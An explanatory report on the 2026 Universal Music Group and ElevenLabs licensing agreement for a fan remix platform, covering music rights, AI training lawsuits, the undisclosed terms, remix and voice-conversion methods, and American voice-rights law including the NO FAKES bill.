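# The 2026 licensing agreement between Universal Music Group and ElevenLabs: its terms and principles

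## The two companies and the rights in a song

Universal Music Group, the world's largest record company, and ElevenLabs, which makes AI models for speech and music, announced a multi-year agreement on 10 September 2026. It covers licensing and joint product development. The first product will be a platform where fans can remix and reinterpret tracks by participating artists. The companies have not published the contract. Several people may hold rights in a single song, and Universal often holds only some of those rights, which limits what the companies can lawfully offer fans.

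Universal earns most of its money from recordings. A record company signs performers, pays for and sells their recordings, and usually owns or controls the recordings afterwards. According to Morningstar's *Universal Music Group NV*, the group has more than a dozen labels, including Interscope, Motown and Def Jam, and its artists include Taylor Swift, Drake and Morgan Wallen. Recordings brought in €2.559 billion of the group's €3.394 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as Schwarzkopp (2026) reported in *Universal Music wächst im dritten Quartal zweistellig*. Music publishing, a separate business that represents songwriters, brought in another €590 million. A publisher owns or manages songs, licenses them and collects the money. Universal's publishing catalogue had about 5 million songs in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 million songs and $288m spent on catalogs*.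 Some of the writers also record for Universal, while others record for rival labels or not at all. Universal leads the market in recordings but is second to Sony in publishing, so Sony may well publish the song behind a hit on a Universal label.

Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dąbkowski founded ElevenLabs in 2022 to build software that reads text aloud in a human-sounding voice. The company has since added transcription, dubbing, sound effects and automated voice agents that handle customers' calls. In August 2025, ElevenLabs (2025) announced Eleven Music, which generates a song, with or without vocals, from a written description. The company now sells its music models to other businesses and runs an app, ElevenMusic, for generating and editing original songs. It will keep the fan platform separate from both. ElevenLabs had licensed music from independent companies before, but the Universal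 agreement is its first with one of the three "majors", Universal, Sony and Warner. In February 2026 it raised $500 million at a valuation of $11 billion, which ElevenLabs (2026) said was more than triple its valuation a year earlier. As Music Business Worldwide noted in *ElevenLabs's $11B valuation is more than twice the size of Suno's*, the company is worth far more than Suno, the AI song generator that Universal is suing, which investors valued at $5.4 billion in June 2026.

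### Recording, composition and voice

A recording, known in the music business as a master, is one fixed performance of a song. A composition is the melody and words, whoever performs them. American law treats these as two works, and different people commonly own and license them, as the U.S. Copyright Office explains in *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright*. The composer and lyricist generally count as a composition's authors. A recording's author is the performer, or the producer who processes and fixes the sounds, according to the Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings*. Contracts then usually pass the composition to a publisher and the recording to a label.

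The two works also earn money under different rules. In the United States, the owner of a recording has a public performance right only for digital transmissions, such as streams. An American station that broadcasts a record over the air therefore pays for the composition but not for the recording.

Copyright protects a recorded performance but not the sound of the performer's voice, so someone who imitates that voice in a new performance has not copied the recording. To protect their voices, performers in the United States rely on the right of publicity, which gives a person control over commercial use of their name, likeness and voice. This right comes mainly from state law and varies from state to state. The Copyright Office has concluded that existing law does not fully address unauthorised digital copies of people and has recommended a federal minimum of protection (Venable, *From Litigation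 to Deals*, 2026).

Take Johnny Cash's "Hurt". Trent Reznor wrote the song, and Reznor's band, Nine Inch Nails, released it in 1994. Before Cash's version came out in 2002, the producer Rick Rubin telephoned Reznor to ask permission for the cover, as Exclaim! reported. Many listeners now think of it as Cash's song, but neither Cash nor his estate owns the rights to it, according to American Songwriter. The recording is different property. The copyright notice on Cash's music video, which Mitchell (2021) reproduces in *Johnny Cash*, names a company called American Recording Company, LLC. (The notice dates from 2002, and the rights may have changed hands since.)

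The rights to Johnny Cash's voice belong to a third party, the John R. Cash Revocable Trust, which controls his publicity rights. The trust has sued Coca-Cola over a commercial that began airing in August 2025, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit over sound-alike singer*. It is suing under the ELVIS Act, a Tennessee statute that protects a person's voice, and alleges that Coca-Cola hired a tribute singer to record the vocals. According to Complete Music Update, the trust's lawyers call the singing "readily identifiable and attributable to Johnny Cash" and cite fans who at first took it for a Cash track they had never heard. The claim does not depend on anyone having copied a Cash recording.

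A fan who added a new drum track to Cash's "Hurt" would be using both the recording and Reznor's composition. A fan who made a synthetic Cash sing a different song would be using his voice and another writer's composition, but possibly no existing recording. A record company that owned the recording of "Hurt" could not authorize either use alone.

### Training a model and using a particular song

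AI adds a further distinction, between training a model on music and using a particular song to make a new track.

Before a music model is released to users, engineers train it by having it process a great many recordings and adjusting its internal settings until it can produce plausible music of its own. Suno admitted in court that building its service meant "showing the program tens of millions of instances of different kinds of recordings". A user who later asks for a sad country ballad gets new audio, without anyone having picked a particular recording for the software to work on.

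A remix, by contrast, starts with a recording that the user chooses, and the software changes it. The track need not have been in the training data. Engineers could train a model only on other people's music and still let fans remix Cash's "Hurt", or train it on every record Cash made without letting fans remix any of them.

So a licence can cover either activity without the other. Venable separates training permissions from output permissions, which govern whether a user may stream, download, sell or remix what the system makes. It treats separately what users may ask the system for, such as a living artist's voice or a sound-alike. It also warns that permission to create one product may not cover training a model or letting other users generate new performances. CMS, another law firm, expects in *AI developers pivot to licensing* (2025) that training, voice likeness and the reuse of compositions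 may come to need separate permissions with separate prices.

Existing deals differ in this way, so calling a service "licensed" does not specify what its licence permits. CMS, relying on press reports, says all three majors licensed their catalogues to the start-up Klay Vision for model training. Warner's reported agreement with Suno goes further. It lets Suno train future models on licensed Warner content, and it also lets users generate music with the voices, names, likenesses and compositions of Warner artists who choose to participate.

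### From lawsuits to licences

Universal went to court before it made these agreements. In June 2024, Universal and the other two major labels, through their American trade body, the RIAA, sued Suno and Udio, whose software generates finished songs on request. The labels accused both companies of "mass infringement" for training on recordings without permission. They sued Suno in Massachusetts, in a complaint that listed 560 recordings, and Udio in New York.

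Suno and Udio both answered that training was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Courts applying it ask, among other things, whether the new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it harms the original's market. Suno relies on two rulings about books, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which California judges found AI training to be transformative, meaning that it put the works to a new purpose. Music Business Worldwide pointed out in *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* that these rulings may not apply as easily to music. The judge in the Anthropic case stressed that the model's output did not resemble the books. The labels complain that Suno's and Udio's output competes with the recordings used to train their models. That seems to be the stronger ground for the labels, because a generated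 pop song can replace another on a playlist without copying any of it.

In October 2025 Universal settled its lawsuit against Udio over past copying. Udio agreed to launch a joint subscription service in 2026 on which fans could customise, stream and share music, using AI trained on licensed music from Universal's artists. Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025) reported that those artists would be paid through both the settlement and the new licences. RTÉ's *Universal says it has struck first deal for AI music creation* (2025) reported that the new model would use only authorised and licensed music.

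The day after the Udio news, Universal and Stability AI announced an alliance to develop tools for artists, producers and songwriters, according to 4o4-ai's summary of their joint release. The Klay licence became public before the end of 2025, and Universal later joined Sony and Warner in investing in Stability AI. The ElevenLabs agreement is the latest of these deals and the first with a company that became known for synthetic speech.

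Warner, another major label, settled with Suno in November 2025 and became its partner. Sony, the third major label, was still suing Udio in July 2026, and Sony and Universal are both still suing Suno.

In the Suno case, the labels used Audible Magic, a service that recognises recordings by their acoustic fingerprint, to search Suno's training data, and in May 2026 they asked to add 61,026 recordings to the suit. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. At that maximum, Suno would owe $84 million for the original 560 recordings and more than $9 billion for the longer list, well above the company's valuation, though a court can award far less.

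Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV refused to add more works to the case. He did, however, let the labels add a claim under section 1201(a) of American copyright law, which forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, as the case tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World recorded. That claim concerns how Suno obtained its recordings from YouTube, not whether training on them was fair. The judge had indicated that the extra works could go in a parallel case, so Universal and Sony filed one on 18 September 2026, covering 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

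On 9 September, the day before the ElevenLabs announcement, Suno launched a set of models called v6, which it said it had developed with the music companies Warner, BMG and Believe. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the training data contained no Universal or Sony recordings. But in their second suit, the labels argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, as Campbell reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026). In its reply on 20 October, Suno again admitted taking training audio from YouTube with a downloading program, YT-DLP, and again pleaded fair use, as PayAuthors described in *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

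On 30 October Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until the judge rules on fair use in the first. The same day Judge Saylor reset the timetable for the first case. Initial expert reports are due on 28 January 2027 and motions that could decide the case without a trial on 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A ruling on fair use is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

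Universal's suits concern recordings, but other plaintiffs have brought claims over the other rights in a song. GEMA, the German society that collects money for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued Suno in Munich over six well-known musical works. Neither side disputed that Suno had trained on all six, according to CMS's *Germany* (2024), a case note since updated. The court ruled on 31 July 2026. Suno disagreed with the decision and said it would examine its options, according to Schwarzkopp's *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (2026). In Massachusetts, the songwriter Jason Isbell and several other musicians have proposed a class action that accuses Suno of exploiting their identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

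Music Business Worldwide expects a fair use ruling in the Suno case to change both sides' bargaining power in licensing talks. If Suno wins, AI companies will have less reason to pay for the music they train on. But a platform like the one ElevenLabs is building would probably still need permission from the owners of a recording and its composition before inviting fans to remix it, and from the singer before offering a copy of their voice.

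## What the published agreement says and leaves out

Nearly everything the public knows about the contract comes from a joint announcement of a few hundred words, which Universal and ElevenLabs published on their websites on 10 September 2026. The companies outlined what they plan to build and left out almost every commercial term.

| Subject | What the companies have disclosed | What they have not disclosed |
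|---|---|---|
| Licence | It runs for several years and is ElevenLabs' first from a major label | Number of years, countries, exclusivity, whether it permits training, whether it includes compositions |
| Fan platform | ElevenLabs will launch it, for remixes, mashups, new interpretations and personalised vocals | Name, launch date, price, whether fans can export or own their tracks |
| Artists and songwriters | The music will come from those who participate | Who they are, how they agree, whether they can withdraw |
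| Money | Artists and songwriters should share in the value and receive fair compensation | Revenue shares, advances, any equity stake, rights to audit ElevenLabs' figures |
| Professional tools | The two companies will develop AI audio products for artists and songwriters | What the tools will do, when they will appear, who will own them |
| Later products | More products and fan experiences will follow | What they are, and whether artists must agree to each one |

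### The licence and the fan platform

The companies call the deal a "multi-year licensing agreement and wider strategic collaboration". The licence lets ElevenLabs use music that Universal controls, and the collaboration is a plan to develop products together. The term "multi-year" leaves the exact length of the deal unclear.

Music Business Worldwide noted that ElevenLabs already had licences from the publisher Kobalt, the music company Believe and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. In August 2025, an interviewer asked its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, whether the company was also negotiating with the three major labels, but he avoided the question, according to Billboard. The Universal agreement followed reports of licensing talks over the past year, according to Music Week's *UMG and ElevenLabs to launch AI-powered music platform*.

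ElevenLabs will launch the platform and presumably run it. Staniszewski describes the deal as combining Universal's "global community and rights management expertise" with ElevenLabs' models and products. That suggests Universal will clear the rights and bring in the artists, while ElevenLabs builds the software.

Fans will use the platform to make remixes, mashups (which combine parts of two or more recordings), "new track interpretations" and "personalized vocal experiences". The companies introduce this list with the word "including", so it is open-ended. A "new track interpretation" might be a rock song turned into a country one, or a new performance of the song by a synthetic singer that uses none of the original recording. *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* (White, 2026) explains that ElevenMusic users can already change a track's genre.

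The vocal feature is the least clear, because neither company has said whose voice it will use. A fan might sing a verse and hear their own voice in the finished track, or have a synthetic version of the star sing a birthday message. The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal* raises the possibility that fans will generate vocals from participating artists, which is plausible because ElevenLabs sells voice cloning.

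The agreement also includes "additional products and fan experiences in the months and years to come". The companies have not explained whether an artist who agrees to remixes also agrees to these.

### Tools for artists and songwriters

Separately from the fan platform, Universal and ElevenLabs will "jointly develop AI audio products for artists and songwriters". They have not named any of these products. ElevenLabs has experience with voices and dubbing, so one might be software that helps a singer release a song in another language, but that is a guess.

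Universal has made similar plans with other companies. Music Business Worldwide reported that Universal's alliance with Stability AI was meant to produce "next-generation professional music creation tools". Universal also formed an alliance with Splice, which supplies samples to music producers, and expected its own artists to help guide the tools' development, according to Sound On Sound. The ElevenLabs announcement does not mention such a role for artists. It is also unclear whether a musician who stays off the fan platform could still use the professional tools.

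### Separation from the Music API and ElevenMusic

The fan platform "will be distinct and offered separately" from ElevenLabs' existing music products. The companies name two of these, the Music API and ElevenMusic. The Music API lets other businesses' software generate music with ElevenLabs' models, so a game, for example, can create its own soundtrack. ElevenMusic is a consumer app with a free tier and a $9.99 monthly subscription. Its users describe a song or upload a track, edit the result section by section, and publish or download it. ElevenLabs also generates music in a third product, ElevenCreative, for people who need a soundtrack for a video or an advert.

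Someone who pays for ElevenMusic or the API should therefore not expect to find Universal recordings to remix. Universal has an obvious reason to want its recordings kept separate, because ElevenMusic users can save finished tracks straight to SoundCloud, and API customers build the music into their own products, where a record company would struggle to track it. The separation has less to do with the software's capabilities, since White says ElevenMusic lets users remix tracks from a community of independent artists.

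Separate products can still run on the same model. ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative have separate subscriptions and prices, but White says both use "the same underlying technology". The fan platform could share a model with them too. If ElevenLabs trained that model on Universal's recordings, those recordings would help shape what API customers generate, even though no customer picked a Universal track. The companies have not said whether the licence allows this.

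ElevenLabs released Music v2.5 in the ElevenMusic app on 11 September, the day after the Universal announcement. In *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet*, Mulliner (2026) wrote that the Universal agreement "is separate from Music v2.5". This probably means that ElevenLabs did not use the new licence to make v2.5, but it does not tell us what the company will use to train later models.

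The Next Web suggested that ElevenLabs "can now offer developers something its rivals cannot", which goes further than the announcement. Developers use the API, and all the companies have said publicly about the API is that the fan platform is separate from it.

### The three principles and fair compensation

The companies state their principles in one sentence. They write that the agreement reflects their "shared commitment to the principles that AI-enabled music innovation should be built responsibly", should "respect human artistry" and should "enable artists and songwriters to share in the value created".

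That sentence discloses no enforceable duty. It describes what "AI-enabled music innovation" in general "should" do, without stating what ElevenLabs or Universal must do. It gives no test of responsibility or respect, no minimum share of the value, and no consequence for falling short. The companies say only that the agreement "reflects" their commitment, so the contract could contain exact obligations or never mention the principles.

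An enforceable clause would be much more specific. For example, it might bar ElevenLabs from training on a recording until the performer had agreed in writing, and require it to remove the recording within 30 days if the performer withdrew consent. Universal could then check whether ElevenLabs had complied and sue if it had not. The real contract may well contain such clauses, but a contract between two companies ordinarily gives rights only to those companies. A songwriter who felt underpaid would usually have to rely on their own contract with a publisher.

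Staniszewski's statement sounds firmer, promising that "we'll" enable artists and songwriters to create experiences for fans "and ensure they are fairly compensated". "Ensure" implies a guaranteed result, but Staniszewski does not say what rate would be fair or who would decide. ElevenLabs probably could not keep this promise alone, because it will presumably pay Universal, which will then pay its artists under contracts that ElevenLabs did not sign.

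Sir Lucian Grainge, Universal's chief executive, has more control over those payments but promised less, saying that responsible AI can "unlock new revenue opportunities for the creative community". ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) attributed the promise of fair compensation to Universal, but Universal's website had published it as a quotation from ElevenLabs' chief executive.

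### "Artist participation" and "licensed music"

According to the announcement, ElevenLabs will build the platform "on licensed music and artist participation". Both halves of that phrase are ambiguous.

Several outlets took participation to mean opt-in, with ElevenLabs allowed to use an artist's work only after that artist agreed. The Next Web wrote of artists "who opt in", and ArtistDirect reported that the platform would use only those artists' music. Engadget's *Universal Music Group is collaborating with ElevenLabs* stayed closer to the announcement's wording, with artists "who want to participate". The companies never use the word "opt-in" in the announcement. An artist might also count as participating because they missed a deadline to object, or because their contract lets the label decide.

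Opt-in is still the most likely meaning. It fits Universal's wider policy on artists' consent, and the platform that Universal is developing with Udio will let artists opt in, according to Music Business Worldwide's *3 things you might have missed from Universal’s Q3 earnings call*.

The companies are also inconsistent about who participates. Under the headline they refer to "tracks from participating artists", but further down they say the music comes from "participating artists and songwriters". They have not said whether a song like "Hurt", where the performer and the writer are different people, would stay off the platform if only one of them refused.

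"Licensed music" could refer to the music that trains the model, the tracks that fans remix, or both. The licence must cover the remixed tracks, because the platform could not lawfully let fans remix participating artists' recordings otherwise. It is unclear whether the licence also covers training, because a model can alter recordings it was not trained on.

ElevenLabs' other publicity suggests that the agreement may cover training. White describes ElevenMusic as "built with licensed music from artists, labels, and publishers". The app's users mostly generate new songs from descriptions, so the phrase presumably refers to training. But Universal was more explicit about training when it licensed Udio. Grainge told investors that the Udio platform would be "ethically trained on authorized and licensed music", Music Business Worldwide reported. The ElevenLabs announcement does not mention training,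 which may reflect a narrower licence or a less careful press release.

The Udio announcement was also clearer about compositions. Universal and Udio said they had signed licences for both recorded music and publishing, according to Newsday. The ElevenLabs announcement's references to songwriters suggest that Universal's publishing arm is involved, but the companies do not confirm it.

### The missing commercial terms

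The companies have not said where the licence applies. Music Business Worldwide called the agreement "global" in its headline, but the announcement uses that word only in Staniszewski's description of Universal's community. Rights to a song can belong to different companies in different countries, so the platform could open later or offer fewer songs in some countries.

Universal has probably not given ElevenLabs an exclusive right to fan remixes. Grainge calls ElevenLabs part of a "growing ecosystem of partners", and Universal already has a deal with Spotify for AI covers and remixes. Universal may have granted a narrower exclusive right, for instance over synthetic vocals. It is also unclear whether ElevenLabs is allowed to sign similar agreements with Sony and Warner, which it would need to do for fans to mash up songs from different labels.

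The companies have not mentioned equity either. Universal has invested in at least one of its AI partners, Stability AI, so a stake in ElevenLabs would have a precedent. If Universal took part of its payment in shares, it would have to decide whether and how to pass their value on to artists.

Audit rights would let Universal inspect ElevenLabs' records. Universal will want them if payments depend on how often fans use each track, because ElevenLabs will be counting the uses. Artists would need some access to the same usage figures to check what Universal pays them.

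The nearest price comparisons are ElevenMusic, at $9.99 a month, and Spotify's planned tool for AI covers and remixes. Spotify is considering charging $4 to $5 a month and launching the tool in the first quarter of 2027, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026).

Fans also do not know whether they will be able to take their tracks off the new platform. Udio stopped downloads as part of its settlement with Universal, and ElevenMusic already blocks them for tracks that reference other artists' songs, as Mulliner explains. A similar restriction there would be unsurprising.

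Some of these terms may become public if ElevenLabs lists on a stock exchange, because companies preparing to list often have to describe their most important contracts to investors. Staniszewski said in February that the company was building towards a listing, according to Music Business Worldwide.

### "First-of-its-kind"

Universal's October 2025 agreement with Udio had already combined a licence with a new product for fans. The announcement of the ElevenLabs deal describes it as a "first-of-its-kind collaboration" that "spans licensing and product development", which is wrong as a description of a licensed platform for fans. The titles of both press releases include the phrase "new licensed AI music creation platform". Bank of America's analysts had already called the Udio deal "a first of its kind agreement", according to *Universal Music Group shares rise after Q3 beat, new deals announced*.

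The Next Web made a similar mistake when it called ElevenLabs the first AI audio company to get a licence from Universal. Udio had one almost a year earlier.

A narrower version of the claim may be true. Universal's deal with Udio centred on a service for fans, and its alliances with Stability AI and Splice centred on tools for professionals. The ElevenLabs agreement covers both, and ElevenLabs is best known for synthetic voices. Universal may not have combined these things in one contract before, though its other contracts are not public either.

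### Developments since September

ElevenLabs' own version of the announcement is written in the first person, leaves out the word "groundbreaking" and mentions the professional tools before the fan platform. The page is dated 10 September and marked as updated on 13 September. On 10 November, its account of the licence, the principles and the platform's features still matched the September text and described the platform as "now in development". It added no new terms, so it is not a second agreement.

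There was no public sign of a launch by the end of November. White's guide to ElevenLabs' music products, updated on 30 November, covers ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative and the API but does not mention the Universal platform.

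## The permissions that remixes, mashups and synthetic vocals need

Universal and ElevenLabs have announced remixes, mashups, new interpretations of existing tracks and personalised vocals, but have not disclosed how the software will make them. Engineers have published general methods for this kind of work, and the choice of method affects whose permission the platform needs. A track that reuses a singer's recorded voice raises different legal questions from one that uses a generated copy of that voice, even if listeners cannot tell them apart.

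### Remixes

A fan remixing a song might keep the vocals and replace the drums. Studios usually record these parts, known as stems, separately and then blend them into the finished track. Universal may be able to give ElevenLabs the original stems for many recordings. Where it cannot, software can estimate them from the finished track, a process called source separation.

*Music-Source-Separation-Training (MSST)* (2026), a paper on software for building such systems, starts from the assumption that a recording is the sum of its stems:

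x(t) = s₁(t) + s₂(t) + … + s_N(t)

Here x(t) is the recording's sound wave at time t, and each s is the wave of one stem. The software must work out every s from x. Many different sets of stems could add up to the same recording, so arithmetic alone cannot find the right one. Engineers therefore train a model on songs for which they have both the finished mix and the stems, until it can pick out the patterns typical of voices, drums and other instruments.

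Many of these models work on a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. An older method estimates a "mask", which gives every cell of the grid a number between 0 and 1. If the vocal mask has 0.8 in one cell, the software sends 80% of the sound there to the vocal stem. Some newer models estimate the stem's spectrum more directly. The open-source program Demucs splits a song into vocals, drums, bass and everything else, and another version also extracts guitar and piano, according to *Interpretable and Perceptually-Aligned Music Similarity with Pretrained Embeddings* (2026).

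Real recordings don't fit the equation exactly, because engineers often apply effects to the whole mix, such as compression, which narrows the gap between loud and quiet passages. *Restore, Separate, Restore* (Morocutti, Karystinaios and Widmer, 2026) presents a system that tries to undo such effects. The system repairs the mix, splits it into eight stems and then cleans up each stem with a model trained on the separator's typical errors. Each stage improved the results on a standard test set.

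*Music Source Separation via Stem Discovery* (Kallinen, Moliner and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that works out which sounds are present in a recording instead of relying on a fixed list of instruments. Its listening tests suggested that flaws from encoding the audio now limit the quality of separators that generate new audio for each stem. Universal's original stems would avoid most of these problems, so ElevenLabs has a practical reason to ask for them.

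The remix contains sounds from the original recording, whichever stems the platform uses. American copyright law gives a recording's owner the exclusive right to make versions in which those sounds are "rearranged, remixed, or otherwise altered in sequence or quality". The platform therefore needs permission from the owner, which for a Universal artist is usually a Universal label.

A remix also needs permission for the composition, because it still plays the song. A licence to stream the song unchanged may not be enough, because copyright owners also control adaptations, which recast or transform an existing work and which American law calls derivative works. Adding a louder drum track probably leaves the composition intact, but a fan who rewrites the chorus or puts new chords under the melody has probably adapted it.

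A remix also uses the singer's voice, but in the United States the platform probably does not need separate permission for the voice when it reuses a recorded performance. The singer Debra Laws sued Sony after Jennifer Lopez's "All I Have" sampled Laws's recording of "Very Special". Sony had licensed the sample from Laws's label, Elektra. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that copyright law overrode her state-law claim over the use of her voice, and said that any remedy lay in her contract with the copyright holder. A Universal singer who dislikes a remix may likewise have to rely on any right of approval in their recording contract.

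### Mashups

A mashup typically puts the vocals of one song over the instruments of another. After separating the stems, the software has to fit them together. Most automatic systems match the songs' tempos and keys and then line up their sections, for example by laying one chorus over the other, according to *AutoMashup* (2025). If the vocals run at 120 beats a minute in A minor and the instruments at 126 in C minor, the software can speed up the vocals by 5% and raise them by three semitones.

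Some pairs of songs still sound bad together, so software can also help choose them. An early system compared harmony and rhythm using fixed rules. *AutoMashup* tests whether general-purpose audio models can choose the songs, and uses a tool called COCOLA to score how well the stems fit together. The scores correlated strongly with people's judgements of the finished mashups. A fan platform could use similar software to recommend pairs, leaving out any song for which it lacked a permission it needed.

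Mashups need the most permissions because they need permission for every right in both songs. For example, a fan might combine two Universal recordings, one of a song by two writers and the other of a song by three. If each writer has a different publisher, the mashup involves five publishers.

| Permission | Who can give it | Number needed | How many Universal could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both recordings | Universal's labels | 2 | 2 |
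| Composition of Song A | The publishers of its two writers | 2 | At most 1 of the 5 composition shares |
| Composition of Song B | The publishers of its three writers | 3 | (included in the limit above) |
| Voices, if the software imitates the singers | The two singers | Up to 2 | None, unless a singer has given Universal that right |

The fan needs seven permissions for a mashup of the original recordings and up to nine if the software also imitates both singers. Universal's publishing arm represents at most one of the five writers, because each writer has a different publisher. So even if Universal grants every permission it can, the fan still needs permission for at least four composition shares.

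American law could reduce this number. Unless the co-owners of a song have agreed otherwise, any one of them can grant a non-exclusive licence to the whole song, provided they share the proceeds with the others. In theory, one publisher for each song would be enough, but Universal's publishing arm could clear only one of the two songs and would still need an outside publisher for the other. In practice, publishers usually license only their own shares, and agreements between writers may prevent them from doing more. In the UK, every co-owner has to agree to the licence.

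Under most publishing contracts, a publisher would also need the songwriter's approval before allowing a clear adaptation, whether a person or an AI model makes it, according to Complete Music Update's *Lucian Grainge says artist consent will be sought on AI deals* (2025). So the five publishers in the example might have to consult all five writers. If each share had a 90% chance of being cleared, independently of the others, the platform would clear all five only 59% of the time.

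The fan might need fewer permissions if the mashup used less of one song. If it takes only a plain drum beat from Song B, it may not use anything protected in that song's composition, so the fan might not need permission from the three publishers. The fan would still need permission to use the recording of the drums. If the mashup takes Song B's bass line or guitar riff, the fan is much more likely to need the publishers' permission too.

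If a song has five publishers, ElevenLabs could hardly contact all of them for each fan's request, so it will need advance permissions that cover a whole class of uses, such as any mashup with another participating song. It will also need reliable records of who owns each share of the song. If permission for one share is missing, ElevenLabs could keep the song off the platform, or perhaps offer it only for uses that do not adapt the composition.

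### New interpretations

Software could turn a rock song into a country song in at least two ways. It could keep the original vocals and generate new instruments around them. Or it could work out the song's melody, chords and words, and generate an entirely new performance that follows them.

If the software keeps the original vocals, the platform needs permission for the recording, just as it does for a remix. An entirely new performance does not copy the recording, however closely it imitates it, so a band can reproduce the arrangement and mood of a hit without the label's permission if it plays everything itself and has the rights to the song.

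Even with that rule, ElevenLabs may still need the label's permission. The software would probably have to copy the original recording to analyse it, and the label also controls the right to copy. A fan service also benefits from advertising the original track and its performer. ElevenLabs would therefore have good reasons to license the recording even if the new version used none of its sounds.

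Whichever method the software follows, it still uses the composition. For ordinary cover versions, American law offers a compulsory licence, which lets musicians pay a set royalty to record a song already released to the public, without needing the owner's consent. They may arrange the song to suit their own style, but may not change its basic melody or "fundamental character". A straightforward country version might stay within those limits, but one with a new chorus and different words almost certainly would not.

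ElevenLabs would take a risk by relying on the compulsory licence, because it cannot know in advance how much each fan will change a song. A direct agreement with publishers could permit or prohibit new words, missing verses and extreme changes of genre, and its terms could vary from song to song. One writer might welcome a comic version of a love song, while another might object to any change in the lyrics.

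### Personalised vocals

Voice conversion makes one person's singing sound like someone else's. A typical system separates the words, notes and timing of a performance from its timbre, the quality that distinguishes one voice from another. It then regenerates the performance with the timbre of the target voice. Other systems generate singing from lyrics and a melody, without an original performance.

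The permissions depend on whose voice the listener hears. Fans who put their own voices into a Universal track can consent to that use themselves, but the platform still needs permission for the composition, and for the recording if it keeps the original instruments. If a fan uses a synthetic version of the star's voice instead, the platform also needs the star's permission. New lyrics may also require the songwriters' approval, even if the star agrees to them.

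A spoken birthday greeting in the star's voice would need only the star's permission if it used no composition or existing recording.

Venable's *AI, Music, Rights, and the Future of Creative Agency* (2026) recommends treating fan creation within an artist's world as a licensed category separate from production tools and voice products. The ElevenLabs platform complicates that division, because "personalized vocal experiences" could also make it a voice product.

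### Voice rights in American states

American singers won cases over imitations long before AI. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler's version of "Do You Want to Dance" for a commercial. It had permission to use the song, but Midler refused to take part, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that Midler could sue under California law. The agency's licence for the composition did not give it the right to imitate her voice in the commercial.

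Midler sued over a deliberate imitation of her voice, and Laws over an authorised use of her actual recording. The two rulings suggest that a fan platform can probably cut up a licensed vocal without permission to use the singer's voice, but should get that permission before generating a recognisable copy of it. It could be hard to tell which case applies if the software changes the words, notes and emotion of a real vocal until little of the original performance remains.

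Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the statute behind the Cash trust's lawsuit against Coca-Cola, can also apply to software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice without authorisation. California's rules on digital replicas include limits on vague replica clauses in contracts with performers who had neither a lawyer nor a union representing them. Without a federal law, rights holders must rely on differing state laws, and some are also trying trademark law, as Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* explains.

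The simplest solution for a national service is to obtain a voice permission that satisfies the strictest state's law. ElevenLabs could in theory switch off the vocal feature in some states, but fans travel and share audio, and the savings would probably be small.

### The NO FAKES bill

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which Congress is considering, would give every person a federal property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. To qualify, a replica would have to be computer-generated, highly realistic and "readily identifiable" as the person. The bill covers performances the person never gave and real ones whose fundamental character has been materially altered.

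It expressly excludes remixing and sampling authorised by the copyright holder. A fan who moved a chorus or put a new beat under a licensed vocal would therefore probably not need a replica licence, but one who generated a new verse in the singer's voice probably would. Using AI to turn a cheerful vocal into a sobbing one is less clear, because that might materially alter the performance, but the platform could argue that it was an authorised remix.

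The version that the Judiciary Committee reported on 24 June would also set conditions for licences. A living adult would have to sign the licence personally, and it could last no more than ten years. It would need a "reasonably specific" description of the intended uses. "AI products" would probably be too vague, while "songs that fans generate on the ElevenLabs platform" might be specific enough. Licences for performers under 18 would need court approval, could last no more than five years, and would have to end by the time the performer turned 18. Licences governed by a collective bargaining agreement would follow different rules.

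These conditions would stop Universal from treating ownership of a recording as permission to clone the singer. The bill would still let Universal sue over unauthorised replicas of artists signed exclusively to it, but that would not automatically let it license replicas of them.

After an artist's licence expired, others could keep using any recording that already contained the licensed replica, within the licence's terms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns more broadly that performers often sign sweeping contracts over their likenesses and could lose control of their voices for years, according to Complete Music Update's *Music industry happy as NO FAKES Act progresses further in US Congress* (2026). The bill offers some protection by requiring a specific description, but a singer with little bargaining power could still sign a detailed licence with very unfavourable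 terms.

Where a contract covers the conduct, liability would apply only if the parties signed it after the bill became law. This seems to exclude voice licences that artists have already granted, and could complicate claims over uses covered by the September agreement between Universal and ElevenLabs. State laws on digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025, including the ELVIS Act, would remain in force, so the platform would have to comply with them as well as the federal statute.

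The bill has broad support but is not law. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its main sponsors, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He had voted for the bill in committee but argued that it was not ready because it might restrict satire and AI-generated political images.

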